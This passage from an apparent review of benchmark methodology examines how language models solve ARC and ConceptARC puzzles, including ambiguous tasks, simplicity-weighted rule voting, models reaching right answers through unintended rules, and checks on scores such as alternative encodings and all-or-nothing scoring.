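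- Flip: 00000 / 00000 / 00000 / 30000 / 33000
- Rotate: 00000 / 00000 / 00000 / 00003 / 00033

If the designer meant a flip, exact-match scoring gives a solver that rotates the grid a zero, the same score as a random grid. Yet the rotation fits every example and is about as simple as the flip, and its answer matches the key in 19 of the 25 cells.

How much this matters depends on the task's other unseen inputs. If there are two more and both are symmetrical like the seen ones, the rotating solver gets 67% raw accuracy but no credit in task accuracy. If all three unseen inputs are symmetrical, it gets full marks, and nobody can tell from the score that it used a different rule. ARC's two attempts would also help a solver that had thought of both rules, since it could submit both answers.

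Hypothesis refinement can't choose between these rules, because both reproduce all three seen examples. The weighted vote that Barber and colleagues use favours the simpler rule, measured by the number of tokens in its description. If *L* is the length of a rule, and *L*min and *L*max are the shortest and longest lengths among the candidates, then

simplicity = 1 − (*L* − *L*min) / (*L*max − *L*min)

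With only two candidates, the shorter description gets 1 and the longer gets 0, even if they differ by only one token. The choice between flipping and rotating would then depend on how GPT-4 happened to word them. A preference for simplicity helps when one rule is clearly simpler, such as when the other adds an exception.

Barber and colleagues tried their weighting in three demonstrations and compared it with a standard method that weights rules only by how well they fit. In the first, objects stretch up or down depending on their column. None of GPT-4's six rules fully captured this, but their weighting got 64% of the cells right, compared with 48% for the standard method. In the second, which used 20 rules for the same kind of puzzle, their weighting got 60% and the standard method 64%. In the third, a shape moves to the centre, and both methods got every cell right.

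Exact-match scoring would count only the last puzzle as solved. Three demonstrations also cannot show which method is better. The weighting is more useful for showing doubt, because it gives a lower probability to cells where the rules disagree.

Careful checking can remove much of the ambiguity that designers can see. After Mondorf and colleagues corrected their generated tasks, each of the ten unseen examples was answered correctly by at least one model on 68.9% of the tasks. Most of the tasks are therefore solvable as intended, but this result doesn't show whether the rest are.

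One task in the original ConceptARC has a misplaced cell in a seen example, and leaving out that task raises o3's score only from 77.1% to 77.6%.

Larger test grids can expose rules that fit a small grid by accident. Qiu and colleagues made larger grids for MiniARC and longer lists for List Functions, without changing the seen examples. Scores under direct prompting fell significantly. Scores from GPT-4's written rules generally fell less, except for task accuracy on MiniARC.

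### Right answers from unintended rules

A designer who checks for ambiguity looks for alternative rules that a person would think of. Language models often find others. Mitchell's group showed this by sorting the rules that the three models gave with their ConceptARC answers into three categories: rules that captured the intended idea, rules that fitted the seen examples in some other way, and rules that did not fit the examples.

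In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This worked on the seen examples but gave the wrong output for the unseen one.

In another task, several shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A partly covered shape often has this property, so the rule gave the right answer. It would fail if a thin frame lay on top of the pile.

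The published percentages for o3, reading text and able to run Python, correspond to these numbers of unseen examples:

| o3's stated rule | Right grid | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|
| intended | 264 | 11 |
| fits the seen examples but unintended | 76 | 61 |
| does not fit the seen examples | 23 | 42 |
| unclear or missing | 0 | 3 |

About 27% of the right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini and 19% for Claude.

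The table also shows that the score is evidence of which kind of rule o3 found. Its grid was right 96% of the time when it had the intended rule, compared with 55% when it had an unintended rule that fitted the examples. More than half of its wrong answers came with an unintended rule of this kind.

For people, 7% of the right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The researchers could not classify the rules for another 19%, because they were missing or unclear. Leaving these answers out raises the figure to 9%. If all of their rules had been unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the size of the difference between people and o3 uncertain.

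People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and values less often. The researchers chose the word lists after looking at the rules, and they describe this comparison as preliminary.

The judgements seem fairly reliable. When four members of the team classified 192 rules independently, pairs agreed 85% of the time. A single example is less reliable as evidence about a model. In three runs on 48 unseen examples, each model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall share of rules in each group was stable.

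Later results suggest that unintended or partial rules are still common, at least in smaller models. In Mondorf and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten unseen examples on 93% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23%. A rule that covers only some cases would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in applying a correct rule.

They tested the first explanation more directly by retraining VARC with 24 seen examples per task instead of three. Its score on the same unseen examples rose from 17.6% to 77.4%, and the share of tasks it solved completely rose from 2% to 58.3%. One would expect these gains if three examples had left many shortcuts open. However, VARC learns by changing its weights, and extra training data usually helps such a network anyway.

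### Checks on a score

New tasks reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers, but they may be harder than the old ones, so their difficulty needs checking. If people, or networks with no earlier exposure, did equally well on both sets, a drop in a language model's score on the new tasks would be much better evidence that it had seen the old ones.

Running the same tasks in several encodings shows how much a model's score depends on the format. For ARC, the encodings could be the usual digits, shuffled digits, symbols and pictures. A model that does well with one encoding and badly with another may be failing to parse the grid rather than to learn the rule, so it helps to have the model state the rule as well.

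The rule a model states can reveal a shortcut even when its answer is right, but it may not be the rule the model used. o3's stated rules matched its output grids in 98% of the text cases that the researchers could judge, but that agreement doesn't show how o3 reached its answers. Grading rules by hand is also slower than running rules written as programs.

All-or-nothing scoring over several unseen examples removes many lucky answers. If an unintended rule has a 55% chance of working on each example, as o3's unintended rules did on average, it has a 17% chance of working on three independent examples and a 0.3% chance on ten. But the examples are rarely independent. Claude's rule for the pile of shapes would have worked on all three of that task's unseen examples, because the same coincidence held in each. More examples help only if they vary the features that a shortcut might use.

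A fair comparison between models and people requires giving both the tasks in the same format. On ConceptARC, o3 scored slightly higher from text than people did from pictures, but it scored far lower when it also worked from pictures. The researchers acknowledge that people might use some of the same numerical shortcuts if they had to work from rows of digits, but nobody has tested this. If they did, some of the unintended rules would come from the format rather than from how language models reason.
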